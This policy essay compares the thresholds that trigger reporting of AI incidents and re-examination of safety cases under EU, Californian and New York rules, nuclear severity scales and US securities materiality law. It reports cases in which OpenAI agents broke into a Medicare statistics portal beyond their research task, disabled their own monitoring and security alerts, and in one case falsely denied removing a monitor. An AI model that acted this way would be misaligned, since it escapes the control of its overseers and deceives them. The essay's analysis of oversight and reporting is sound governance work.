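DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which has drawn complaints from industry. A blackout that ends after two days, for example, is serious but may not be "irreversible". The European Commission published draft guidance on the definition in September 2025, but only for the duty under Article 73.

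Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. Of the duties compared here, this comes closest to re-examining a safety argument. The code covers re-examination in a separate measure, which sets conditions for updating a developer's written justification.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which the law defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

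1. Someone obtains or alters a model's weights without authorisation, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

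A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

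Only the fourth kind of incident covers potential harm. It requires that the model used deception, so a model that openly switched off its monitoring would not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories and the same figures. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. IRMI lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

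A developer in California has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer has 72 hours from deciding that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so. The second condition prevents a developer from delaying the deadline by putting off the decision, as some American nuclear sites did. Both states allow only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

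New York had earlier chosen a very different trigger. In the version the legislature passed in 2025, a "safety incident" was either a known case of critical harm or one of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the four, which include a critical failure of technical or administrative controls and a model acting without a user's request. An early print of the bill from the New York State Senate set the threshold for critical harm at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

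That trigger was close to a claim-based one, because it required a report when an event showed that the risk was higher than before, even if nobody had been hurt. It was also much harder to apply. Many times a day, a model does something its user didn't ask for, so whether an event had to be reported depended on what counted as "demonstrable evidence". The 2026 amendments replaced the trigger with California's list.

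In both states the developer decides whether an event qualifies, although members of the public can also file reports. The reports are exempt from public records laws. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028, so outsiders cannot yet see how developers interpret the fourth category. Neither law requires a developer to restrict the model or review its safety argument after filing a report.

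### Choices behind a threshold

Lawmakers have to decide whether potential harm counts, as it often does outside AI. Australian rail operators must report any incident that "has, or could have, caused significant property damage, serious injury or death", according to ONRSR's *Reporting Requirements for Notifiable Occurrences* (2019). WorkSafe Victoria explains that employers in the state of Victoria must report a leak or an explosion that exposed someone to serious and immediate danger, even if that person was unhurt.

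Potential harm is harder to judge for AI. If a train passes a red signal and stops 50 metres short of another train, its speed and weight show roughly how much damage a collision would have done. If an agent breaks into a server and then stops, the potential harm depends on what it would have done next, and the developer can always say the agent would have done nothing more.

A threshold can apply to one event or to a total. The thresholds in California's SB 53 apply to a "single incident", a term the law does not define. Suppose an AI agent steals $6,000 from each of 200,000 people, or $1.2 billion in all. The thefts pass the $1 billion threshold if they count as one incident, but not if each counts separately. A limit on the yearly total would avoid this problem, but someone would have to collect the cases and add them up, as drug companies do when they pool heart attacks from several trials.

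Lawmakers must also decide whether losing control of a model is reportable in itself. If a criminal group steals a model's weights, a developer that has signed the EU code must report the theft within five days. California does not require a report until somebody is injured, unless the theft falls under another category of reportable incident. But a safety argument that relies on only vetted users having access fails as soon as the weights are stolen.

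The last choice is how many false alarms to accept for each real problem caught. Suppose an examination costs *E*, the event has a probability *p* of pointing to a real problem, and finding that problem in time would prevent a loss *L*. The examination is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *E*. A $100,000 examination that could prevent a $1 million loss is worthwhile when *p* is above 1 in 10. If it could prevent a $1 billion loss, *p* only needs to be above 1 in 10,000.

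By this reasoning, a law meant to prevent catastrophes should respond to quite weak signals. California's and New York's laws were written with catastrophes in mind, but three of their four categories require someone to have been harmed already. The best argument for this high threshold is that *L* shrinks as reports pile up, because an examination prevents nothing if nobody has time to do it properly. The FDA's audit of urgent drug reports found about six useless reports for each useful one, which is a small burden if somebody reads them all carefully.

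The proposed FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, as California's law does.

### Severity scales and the nuclear model

A scale can distinguish more levels of severity than a single threshold. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions in 2024 that separate AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly cause it. They rank serious incidents and disasters above ordinary incidents. Freshfields reports that the European Commission wants its incident monitoring to match the OECD's framework where possible, although Article 3(49) leaves hazards out. The MIT AI Incident Tracker scores reported incidents separately for several kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss.

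Other proposals follow the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES, which dates from 1990. It has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima were both rated level 7. Officials rate an event by its effects on people and the environment, by the release or spread of radiation inside the plant, and by the damage to "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards that prevent an accident.

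Because of the third measure, an event can get a high rating without hurting anyone. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. No radiation escaped, but American regulators rated the event at level 3, the highest level the scale allows for damage to safeguards alone.

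Officials rate a near miss by how bad an accident could have been and how many safeguards were still working. An AI scale could use the same two criteria to cover many near misses, but anyone applying it would need a list of the safeguards and what each was supposed to stop. A severity scale that handles near misses well is therefore somewhat less simple, since it needs information that belongs in a safety case.

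INES was designed to tell the public how serious an event is. Its user manual advises against using the ratings to choose which events to learn from, because minor events can provide important lessons.

### Two cases in which nobody was hurt

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

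The breach did little harm, but it has serious consequences for safety claims. OpenAI had asked the agent for research, not hacking, so the breach contradicts any claim that agents break into systems only when their task involves doing so. The agent had also tried another institution first, so a single accident is an unlikely explanation. Like the agents in the Hugging Face attack, it ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's public models, so the breach does not refute claims about those models.

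The breach also counts against OpenAI's monitoring. The company's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. If OpenAI had noticed the breach at the time, the company would have had this counterexample three weeks before agents found the Hugging Face credentials.

OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, about the Medicare breach on 10 September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff did not see the email until the next afternoon. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the prime minister complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure, and that three other government systems may have been compromised.

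If the agent had breached a European portal instead, and the breach had counted as serious, the code's five-day limit would have expired by 17 August. California's law would probably not have required a report at all, because the breach injured nobody and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI.

In the second case, two OpenAI agents disabled monitoring. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team while making a repair. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages during a search of the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that a GPT-6 Astra agent moving a program had removed its monitoring to match another version. The agent then told the user it had not removed the monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*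 (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not rank these among its most severe incidents. That may be a fair judgement of the harm, but many other safety claims depend on the monitor running. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The false denial is also a problem for any developer that checks what its agents did by asking them.

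OpenAI says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. Whether the agents were evading oversight or following instructions too literally matters for the repair, but the monitoring claim needs re-examination either way, because agents can turn off the monitor. Under California's law, however, whether an event qualifies depends on the agent's methods. The first agent apparently deceived nobody, so its case does not qualify. The second made a false statement, but lawyers could argue over whether it used the lie to subvert the monitoring and whether the event materially increased catastrophic risk.

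The public learned of these cases because OpenAI chose to publish them. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI issued on 16 September, set up a voluntary system for disclosing such behaviour and came with six reports.

### A death that the safety case had allowed for

A hypothetical hospital system checks 40,000 scans a year for tumours, and 400 of them show one. Its safety case allows for it to miss 3% of these, or 12 a year, because the doctors who previously read the scans missed more. By the end of September it has missed ten, and one of those patients has died as a result.

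Under Article 73, the provider has to report the death within ten days. But the safety case predicted nine missed tumours by then, and there were ten. If the claimed rate is right, the chance of ten or more is about 41%. The death is tragic, but the hospital foresaw such deaths when it accepted the system, and this one gives no reason to doubt the claimed rate. If eight of the ten missed tumours had come from one new scanner, the hospital would need to reopen the safety case, even if every patient had survived.

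The table compares this death with the other events, as if each had happened within reach of the European and Californian rules.

| Event | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in California? | Contradicts a safety claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan system misses a tumour and the patient dies | Yes, within 10 days | No, not a frontier model | No |
| Agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Perhaps, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not | Yes |
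| Agent switches off security alerts | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Agent removes a monitor and denies it | Probably not | Arguable | Yes |

### What severity thresholds do well

A developer that used these thresholds to decide when to reopen its safety argument would examine the wrong event in the table and might miss the other three. Severity thresholds still have advantages over a claim-based trigger.

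Outsiders can check whether an event meets a severity threshold. A coroner or a hospital can tell that someone has died without reading the safety case, which the developer may keep secret. The developer can dispute what caused the death, but it can't describe the death as benign. It also gains nothing by making the safety case's claims vague, because vagueness can disable a trigger based on those claims but not a threshold of one death.

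A severe event may also reveal an assumption that nobody wrote down. The engineers who examine the event may find that the safety case allowed for it, as in the hospital, and can then close the matter quickly. Or they may find a hazard that is missing from the safety case.

A higher severity threshold more accurately identifies events that should reopen a safety argument. Probably no developer has written a safety case that accepts 51 deaths in one incident, so an event on that scale would almost certainly contradict the argument for the model that contributed to it. But that warning comes too late for the people it was meant to protect. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but also catches more events like the death in the hospital.

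## Securities law: what makes new information material

AI incident laws mostly classify events by how much harm they caused, whereas American securities law classifies information by how much it matters to someone's decision. A company that sells shares may not mislead investors about anything "material", meaning anything important enough to affect their decisions under a test that courts have refined over 50 years. The EU's code of practice for AI developers also uses the word, in the phrase "materially undermined". Someone who approves an AI system based on its safety case is in a similar position to an investor who buys shares based on a company's accounts, because both need to know which later facts they can't ignore.

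### The reasonable shareholder

In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries from TSC's founder and his family and put five of its people on TSC's board of ten. The board then proposed to sell the whole company to National in exchange for National's shares and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. TSC's shareholders had to vote on the deal, and the two companies sent them a joint statement about it. A shareholder called Northway sued, arguing that the statement left out material facts.

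In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court set the test for when a missing fact counts as material. There must be a "substantial likelihood" that the fact would matter to a reasonable shareholder who was choosing how to vote. The fact must be likely to have significantly altered the "total mix" of information the shareholder had, but nobody has to prove that it would have changed the vote. The Court rejected the appeals court's broader test, under which a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder "might consider" it "important". It reasoned that almost anything might be important, so companies afraid of lawsuits would bury their shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information", making it harder to vote sensibly.

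Under the "total mix" standard, a fact's importance depends on what people already know. The statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. The Court did not find this omission obviously important, because the statement did say that National owned 34% of TSC and that National's president was one of its five nominees on TSC's board.

An omission about the price was harder to judge. The statement said that TSC's shareholders would get a substantial premium, and the market prices it listed implied 22% for ordinary shares. It left out an investment bank's valuation of the warrants at about $3.50 each, below their market price of $5.25, which reduced the premium to 2%. The companies replied that news of the deal had already raised TSC's share price, and that the premium was 14% over the earlier prices. The Court left it to a trial to decide whether the omission was material.

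The Court also explained that leaving out National's 34% stake and its five directors would have been a clearly material omission, one that misled shareholders even if nobody could say for certain that National controlled TSC. By the same reasoning, an engineer who finds strong signs of a defeater should tell the people relying on the safety case before anyone has confirmed the defeater.

### Merger talks that might come to nothing

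Basic Incorporated, which supplied the steel industry, began merger talks with Combustion Engineering in September 1976. During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978, its board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued because they believed the denials had kept the price down.

In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a rule that merger talks become material only when the two sides have agreed in principle on the price and structure of the deal. Basic had argued for this rule because talks may collapse before then, and news of them could raise false hopes. The Court answered that investors can understand that a merger may fall through. A company may have good reasons to keep its talks secret, but those reasons don't affect whether the talks are important to an investor.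 The Court also held that any rule that makes a single fact decisive will treat either too much or too little information as material. For the same reason, it rejected the appeals court's rule, under which Basic's denial of the talks automatically made them material.

For an uncertain event, the Court instead weighed its probability against its magnitude. Suppose a share is worth $20 if the company stays independent and $46 if a merger goes through. Even a 10% chance of a merger adds $2.60, or 13%, to its value, which most investors would want to know about. Merger talks can therefore be material while the merger is still unlikely.

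To estimate the probability, the Court looked at the company's own conduct, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between senior people. An AI developer's conduct can be just as informative. For example, a developer that has taken ten engineers off other work to examine a reported fault can hardly claim that the report was too speculative to mention.

### Complaints about a cold remedy

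Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a cold remedy applied inside the nose. According to the shareholders who later sued, the company received reports from 1999 to 2004 that some users had lost their sense of smell. The New York Times says that Matrixx did not disclose these reports, and that Zicam made up about 70% of its sales by the shareholders' calculations. In 2003 Matrixx told investors that it was "poised for growth". Its share price fell sharply in 2004 after a television programme reported a possible link between Zicam and loss of smell.

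In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), Matrixx argued that reports of users losing their sense of smell could not be material because they were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain them. The trial judge had accepted this argument and dismissed the case. At oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, the company stressed that the shareholders alleged at most 23 reports, while it had sold millions of products. Colds can also damage the sense of smell, so some users would have lost theirs anyway.

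The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead. Cooley's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality* explains the Court's reasoning that reasonable investors may act on evidence that is not statistically significant, because doctors and regulators do. The rules for drug trials already allow action on such evidence, since a single case of a rare condition strongly associated with drugs can require an urgent report.

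Reichertz's *A MATRIXX Revolution, Part II* notes that the FDA received nearly 500,000 adverse event reports in 2009. Patients taking any popular drug will fall ill for other reasons, and the Court required something more than the existence of reports to make them material. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011), the reports' "source, content, and context" could supply it. Some of the reports about Zicam came from medical professionals. The reports described the same unusual injury, and they concerned the product on which Matrixx depended. If they implied even a one in ten chance that Matrixx would have to withdraw Zicam, the expected loss was 7% of the company's sales.

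Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* agrees that the shareholders should not have had to show statistical significance, but it argues for a narrow reading of the Court's remarks about causation. Individual case reports are weak proof that a drug caused an injury. That weakness is compatible with the ruling, because evidence can be too weak to prove a cause and still strong enough to justify looking for one. To trigger a reassessment, evidence only needs to be strong enough to justify looking.

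In 2009 the FDA warned people not to use the products and Matrixx recalled them. Materiality depends on what the company knew at the time, so these later events do not show that the reports were material in 2003.

### The 5% rule of thumb

Many accountants used to treat an error in a company's accounts as immaterial if it was smaller than 5%. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) rejected exclusive reliance on this rule. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American securities markets.) In the bulletin's example, several errors together overstate a company's profit by 4%, and nobody may assume that they are immaterial just because 4% is less than 5%. The staff accept the rule of thumb as a first step, but a smaller error can still be material if, for example, it:

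- hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations;
- turns a loss into a profit;
- increases the managers' pay;
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

Suppose analysts expect a company to make a profit of $100 million. It makes $98 million but reports $100 million. The error is only about 2%, but it hides the bad news investors were looking for, that the company missed the forecast.

The SEC acted partly because some companies were using "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported earnings, according to an SEC announcement. Once managers know that nobody will question an error below 5%, they can choose an error of 4.9%. An AI developer could similarly stop evaluating a model whenever its score approaches the threshold that would require stronger safeguards.

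The bulletin also requires companies to consider errors individually and together. It gives the views of the SEC's staff and is not a binding rule.

Managers can also use judgement to excuse large errors. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied letters between companies and the SEC. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a large amount and in several periods. These companies may not be typical, because SEC staff had chosen to write to them. But the finding suggests that passing a numerical threshold in a safety trigger should always oblige someone to review the safety case, though a result below the threshold should never be enough to rule out a review.

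### Disclosing a cyberattack within four days

In 2023 the SEC applied the idea of materiality to cyberattacks. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which listed companies announce important events, a company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident. The rule passed by three votes to two, as JD Supra reports. It sets two time limits:

1. The company must decide whether the incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it.
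2. If the answer is yes, the company must file the form within four business days of that decision.

Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) notes that the four days run from the decision rather than the discovery, and that the SEC originally proposed stricter wording for the first limit. The rule therefore has the same weakness as the American deadline for reporting non-fatal drug reactions, because the company makes the decision that starts the clock and has no fixed number of days in which to make it.

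Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* explains that the SEC does not let a company delay its report just because an investigation is still going on. If attackers have reached its "crown jewels", the company may know enough to call the incident material before it knows everything they did. It can add missing details in an amendment, within four business days after they become available. The US Attorney General can delay disclosure in narrow cases involving national security or public safety.

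A safety trigger could work the same way. Staff would reopen the safety case on the day they learned that a claim was in doubt, and fill in the details later.

Some companies began using Item 1.05 for incidents they had not judged material. In May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporate finance division asked them to keep it for material ones, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC director of corporate finance issues guidance on disclosure of cybersecurity*. Companies can announce other incidents under a different item of the form. If they used Item 1.05 for both, investors would not know whether a filing was a serious warning or just a precaution. A safety team has the same problem if it sends every odd result to the same committee under the same label.

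*SEC Item 1.05*, an unsigned online profile of the rule, counts about 60 filings by mid-2026, or roughly two a month since the rule took effect in December 2023. If that is right, reports have not overwhelmed the SEC's system as they have the FDA's. The low number does not show whether companies are judging materiality correctly, because outsiders cannot count the incidents that companies decided were immaterial.

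Trading normally continues while a company decides whether new information is material, so people keep buying its shares at a price that may be wrong. Similarly, people keep using a lift while its owner considers what the brake test means.

### The reasonable decision-maker

An AI developer can adapt the test by replacing the investor with the decision-maker who approved the system because of its safety case. A field event is then material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person in that position would consider it important in deciding whether to approve the system now.

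This test covers both kinds of defeater. Someone who approved the office lift because of a brake test would want to know that the brake had slipped, or that the scale used in the test was wrong. The broken wrist would not be material, because the accepted rate of such injuries was already part of the total mix. In OpenAI's case, an executive who had approved the hacking tests because each agent worked alone would surely have thought it important that the agents were exchanging messages.

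The safety case should name the decision-maker, because a release committee, a board and a regulator may have relied on different claims. "Reasonable" also can't just mean "typical of this company", because a manager whose bonus depends on keeping the product on sale may sincerely believe that very little new information is important.

Weighing probability and magnitude helps when nobody yet knows whether a report is true. Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that manages customers' servers. The developer estimates in its safety case that the agent will cause $3 million of damage a year, and has agreed to accept up to $5 million. The estimate depends on a monitor that stops destructive commands. The table shows three hypothetical pieces of news.

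| News | Chance that it is true | Yearly damage if true | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sometimes restarts servers at busy times | 100% | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| A researcher says that certain wording gets destructive commands past the monitor | 10% | $100 million | $12.7 million |
| Five unrelated reports each describe a different way past the monitor | 0.5% each | $100 million | $5.4 million |

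The second estimate is 0.9 × $3 million + 0.1 × $100 million = $12.7 million. The researcher is probably wrong, but the report is clearly material. A developer that waited for confirmed findings would spend its time on the restarts, which barely change the estimate.

The 10% is a guess, but the estimate exceeds the $5 million limit if the chance that the researcher is right is above about 2%. Staff who disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 30% can therefore still agree that the report is material.

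The last row shows why the SEC's staff want errors added up. Any one of the five reports alone would raise the estimate to only about $3.5 million. If the reports are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.995^5, or about 2.5%, and the combined estimate is over the limit.

An event can also be material even if it doesn't push the estimate past the limit. The TSC test doesn't require anyone to show that the information would have changed the decision. A reasonable decision-maker would want to know if the estimate rose from $3 million to $4.8 million, because almost no margin would be left.

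Multiplying probability by cost works badly for catastrophes. If the worst outcome would cost $1 trillion, a report that raised its yearly probability by only two in a million would add $2 million to the estimate and use up the whole margin. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely, so almost any report could look material, and the avalanche of trivial information would return. The problem hardly arises with shares, because a shareholder can't lose more than the shares cost. For catastrophic risks, a developer does better to ask whether the event contradicts a claim or removes its evidence, and to use the calculation only for more ordinary harms.

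### How far the comparison holds

In all three cases the Supreme Court settled the test and left others to decide, after hearing evidence, whether the company had broken the law. It said this judgement requires "delicate assessments", which can take courts years. An engineer who gets an alert at night has neither that much time nor a jury, so the Court's objection to bright-line rules carries less weight for safety triggers. A few fixed events, such as an agent reaching the internet, can trigger an immediate assessment of materiality, and the open-ended test can cover events that nobody thought to list.

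Securities law also governs what a company tells people, not whether it studies a problem again. Under the rule at issue in Matrixx, a company has to disclose a material fact only when its silence would make something it has said misleading. HBW Insight (2011) notes that companies can therefore control what they must disclose by controlling what they say. A developer could likewise make the claims in a safety case too vague for any event to contradict. A trigger needs an explicit duty to re-examine the case, much as Item 1.05 adds an explicit duty to disclose.

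When a company discloses bad news, investors can reassess the shares themselves, and the price usually changes within minutes. The claims in a safety case, however, stay the same until somebody is told to examine them, and most of the people at risk can't escape that risk the way investors can by selling their shares.

Securities law protects investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. In Matrixx the two coincided, because a remedy that destroyed people's sense of smell was also bad for sales. These interests align less well when the harm falls on outsiders. The break-in at the Medicare portal did little damage and might not have changed what an investor would pay for shares in OpenAI, but it contradicted a claim about when agents break into systems. Conversely, losing a large customer would be material to investors without affecting the safety case.

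Courts defined "material" over decades, in lawsuits brought by people who had lost money and could demand the company's documents. A voluntary safety policy has no such plaintiffs, so no court decisions accumulate to define its terms. A developer could partly make up for this by publishing examples of events it did and did not judge material, with its reasons. Outsiders could then see whether the developer applied its test consistently, although they still could not force it to. The US Department of Energy does something like this for nuclear contractors by publishing its example of the earthquake study.

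### When the AI developer sells shares

In late October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its registration statement (an S-1) for a sale of shares, and it made a further filing on 2 November. The S-1 warns investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

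Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take more than four and a half hours. The Supreme Court worried about disclosures this long in 1976, though a warning about human extinction is not trivial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. If he is right, investors have a very long list of risks and little help in telling which ones matter most.

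When a developer files with the SEC, some of its safety statements carry legal consequences. Rule 10b-5, the anti-fraud rule in Basic and Matrixx, forbids false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the sale of shares. If a listed developer tells investors that its monitoring works and knows that agents have been switching it off, shareholders who lose money may be able to sue. General warnings do not always protect a company. The shareholders in Matrixx complained that the company had warned of possible lawsuits over Zicam when people had already filed some. A developer that warns that its models "could" escape from a test environment, after one has done so, would be open to the same complaint.

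The threat of lawsuits could also make safety cases worse. Specific claims, such as "the monitor stops 99% of destructive commands", are the most useful for setting triggers but also the easiest for a plaintiff to quote. The company's lawyers may prefer "we use monitoring to reduce risk", which almost no event could contradict. If the product earns much of the company's revenue, reopening its safety case may itself be material news, which gives the company a reason not to reopen it.

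Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the filing says the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Sudden success would be excellent news for shareholders, but it could also defeat any safety argument that relies on the model being unable to do such work, so engineers should then revisit the safety case.

Item 1.05 also applies to a developer once its shares are listed. The theft of a leading model's weights would probably be material, since the weights are among the company's most valuable property, and the developer would have to disclose it even if the thief had not yet used them. California's law would usually require a report only after someone was hurt. But Item 1.05 covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information. If a listed developer's agents broke into another company's servers,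 as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the developer might not have to file under this rule unless its own systems were at risk too.

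## The EU Code of Practice: stating in advance when the justification fails

An AI developer that signs the EU's code of practice has to write down why its model's risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. If one of those things happens, the developer has to assess the model again. Securities law can force a company to disclose bad news, but it doesn't require anyone to re-examine a safety argument.

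The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code and published the final version in July 2025. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the safety and security rules, which apply only to the most advanced models and concern what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it follows these rules, covers four such risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

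### The justification and its conditions

By the time it puts a model on the European market, a signatory must normally give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Under Measure 7.2, the report has to contain:

- a detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable;
- the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold;
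- an account of how the developer decided to go ahead, including any influence from outsiders.

The justification serves as a safety case, and the conditions under which it would fail are the defeaters the developer can foresee. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's inability argument complained that the company never stated what behaviour would invalidate it. Google has signed the Code, so it has to state this in its Model Reports.

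The justification must also include a safety margin, in case tests underestimate the model or users bypass a safeguard. A condition can therefore occur, and the justification can fail, before the model has harmed anyone.

### Three conditions for an imagined model

Suppose a developer sells a model that writes and repairs software. It considers the risk of cyberattacks acceptable for two reasons. A monitor blocks at least 95% of requests for help with an attack, and only vetted security firms can use a version that doesn't refuse such requests. The Model Report lists three conditions under which this justification would fail:

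1. The monitor misses more than 70 requests in a monthly test of 1,000 new ones.
2. Anyone outside the vetted firms gains access to the version without refusals.
3. The cyber threat landscape changes significantly.

The condition about the monitor is clear enough that a junior employee could apply it using the test results. At the claimed 5% miss rate, the developer expects 50 misses a month, and the chance of more than 70 is about 0.2%. If the true rate rose to 10%, the test would almost certainly produce more than 70.

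The condition about access needs no statistics, because one stolen password meets it.

The condition about the threat landscape has no clear criterion for when it is met. After AISI's Zero Energy results, one engineer could have argued that the landscape had changed, and a colleague could have pointed to the limits of the test. They could not have used the condition to settle the disagreement. The developer has put off deciding what counts as significant until the model is earning money.

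A better version would be "a model that anyone can download breaks into a named test network in at least five of ten runs". It would also alert the developer to danger from other companies' releases.

However, sharp conditions are narrow. If the monitor missed every request written in Portuguese, and the monthly test contained only a few of these, the total could easily stay below 70. The developer would then have to rely on the general rule for updates.

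### What counts as grounds for an update

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds. The first is that a condition listed in the Model Report has occurred. The signatory can hardly dismiss such an event as immaterial, because it stated in advance that its justification would no longer hold if the event occurred.

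The table pairs the other four with invented events.

| Grounds | Event |
|---|---|
| The model's abilities, its tendencies or what it has access to have changed or will change materially | The developer lets the model control a web browser, or spend ten times as much computing power on each answer |
| The way people use the model, or build it into other systems, has changed or will change materially | Power companies start using a coding model in their control rooms |
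| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | A rival's model escapes from a test but does no damage |
| New developments materially undermine the evaluations, improve evaluation methods or suggest that the assessment is inaccurate | Researchers find that the model recognises when someone is testing it |

The example about incidents is much broader than the Code's duty to report serious incidents, because it includes near misses. It also covers incidents involving other developers' models. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, every signatory with a similar model had a reason to review its own justification.

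The Code is less clear about whether every near miss requires an update. The example covers all near misses if read alone, but only those that materially undermine the justification if read with the general rule. The second reading is more practical, since a developer with a popular model could otherwise have to update its report every week. But it also lets a developer conclude, without much investigation, that a near miss changed nothing.

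The last row of the table covers undercutting defeaters, including the discovery that an evaluation doesn't predict what the model does in real use. The Code's examples also include a material improvement in evaluation methods. This goes further than the US Department of Energy's guide, which doesn't treat a better method of analysis as a reason in itself to doubt the old result. Evaluation methods for AI improve quickly, so a developer that took the Code's example literally might never finish updating. It could reasonably begin by checking whether the new method is likely to change its answer.

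### Noticing the grounds

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor their models after release, partly to find out whether a Model Report needs updating. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, and checking public forums and known malware for signs of misuse.

Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement doesn't apply to models that qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. An outsider can therefore discover that a claim is false and publish that finding, which is harder in most of the industries that use safety cases.

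The developer still decides whether it has reasonable grounds for an update. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, interprets the part of the Code that divides responsibility for risk into four roles: oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. The Code doesn't specify which role decides whether the grounds are reasonable. The executive in charge of monitoring, such as a chief risk officer, is probably the best candidate, because the Code's suggested arrangement doesn't allow that person to also run research or products.

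### The reassessment and its deadlines

Grounds for an update require more than a new paragraph in the Model Report. Under Measure 1.2, the developer has to carry out a full assessment:

1. Identify the systemic risks from the model.
2. Analyse each one, using evaluations and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm is.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

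The developer can reuse any part of the previous assessment that is still appropriate. If the only change is that the coding model's monitor has got worse, the developer does not need to repeat its tests for biological weapons.

| Task | Time limit |
|---|---|
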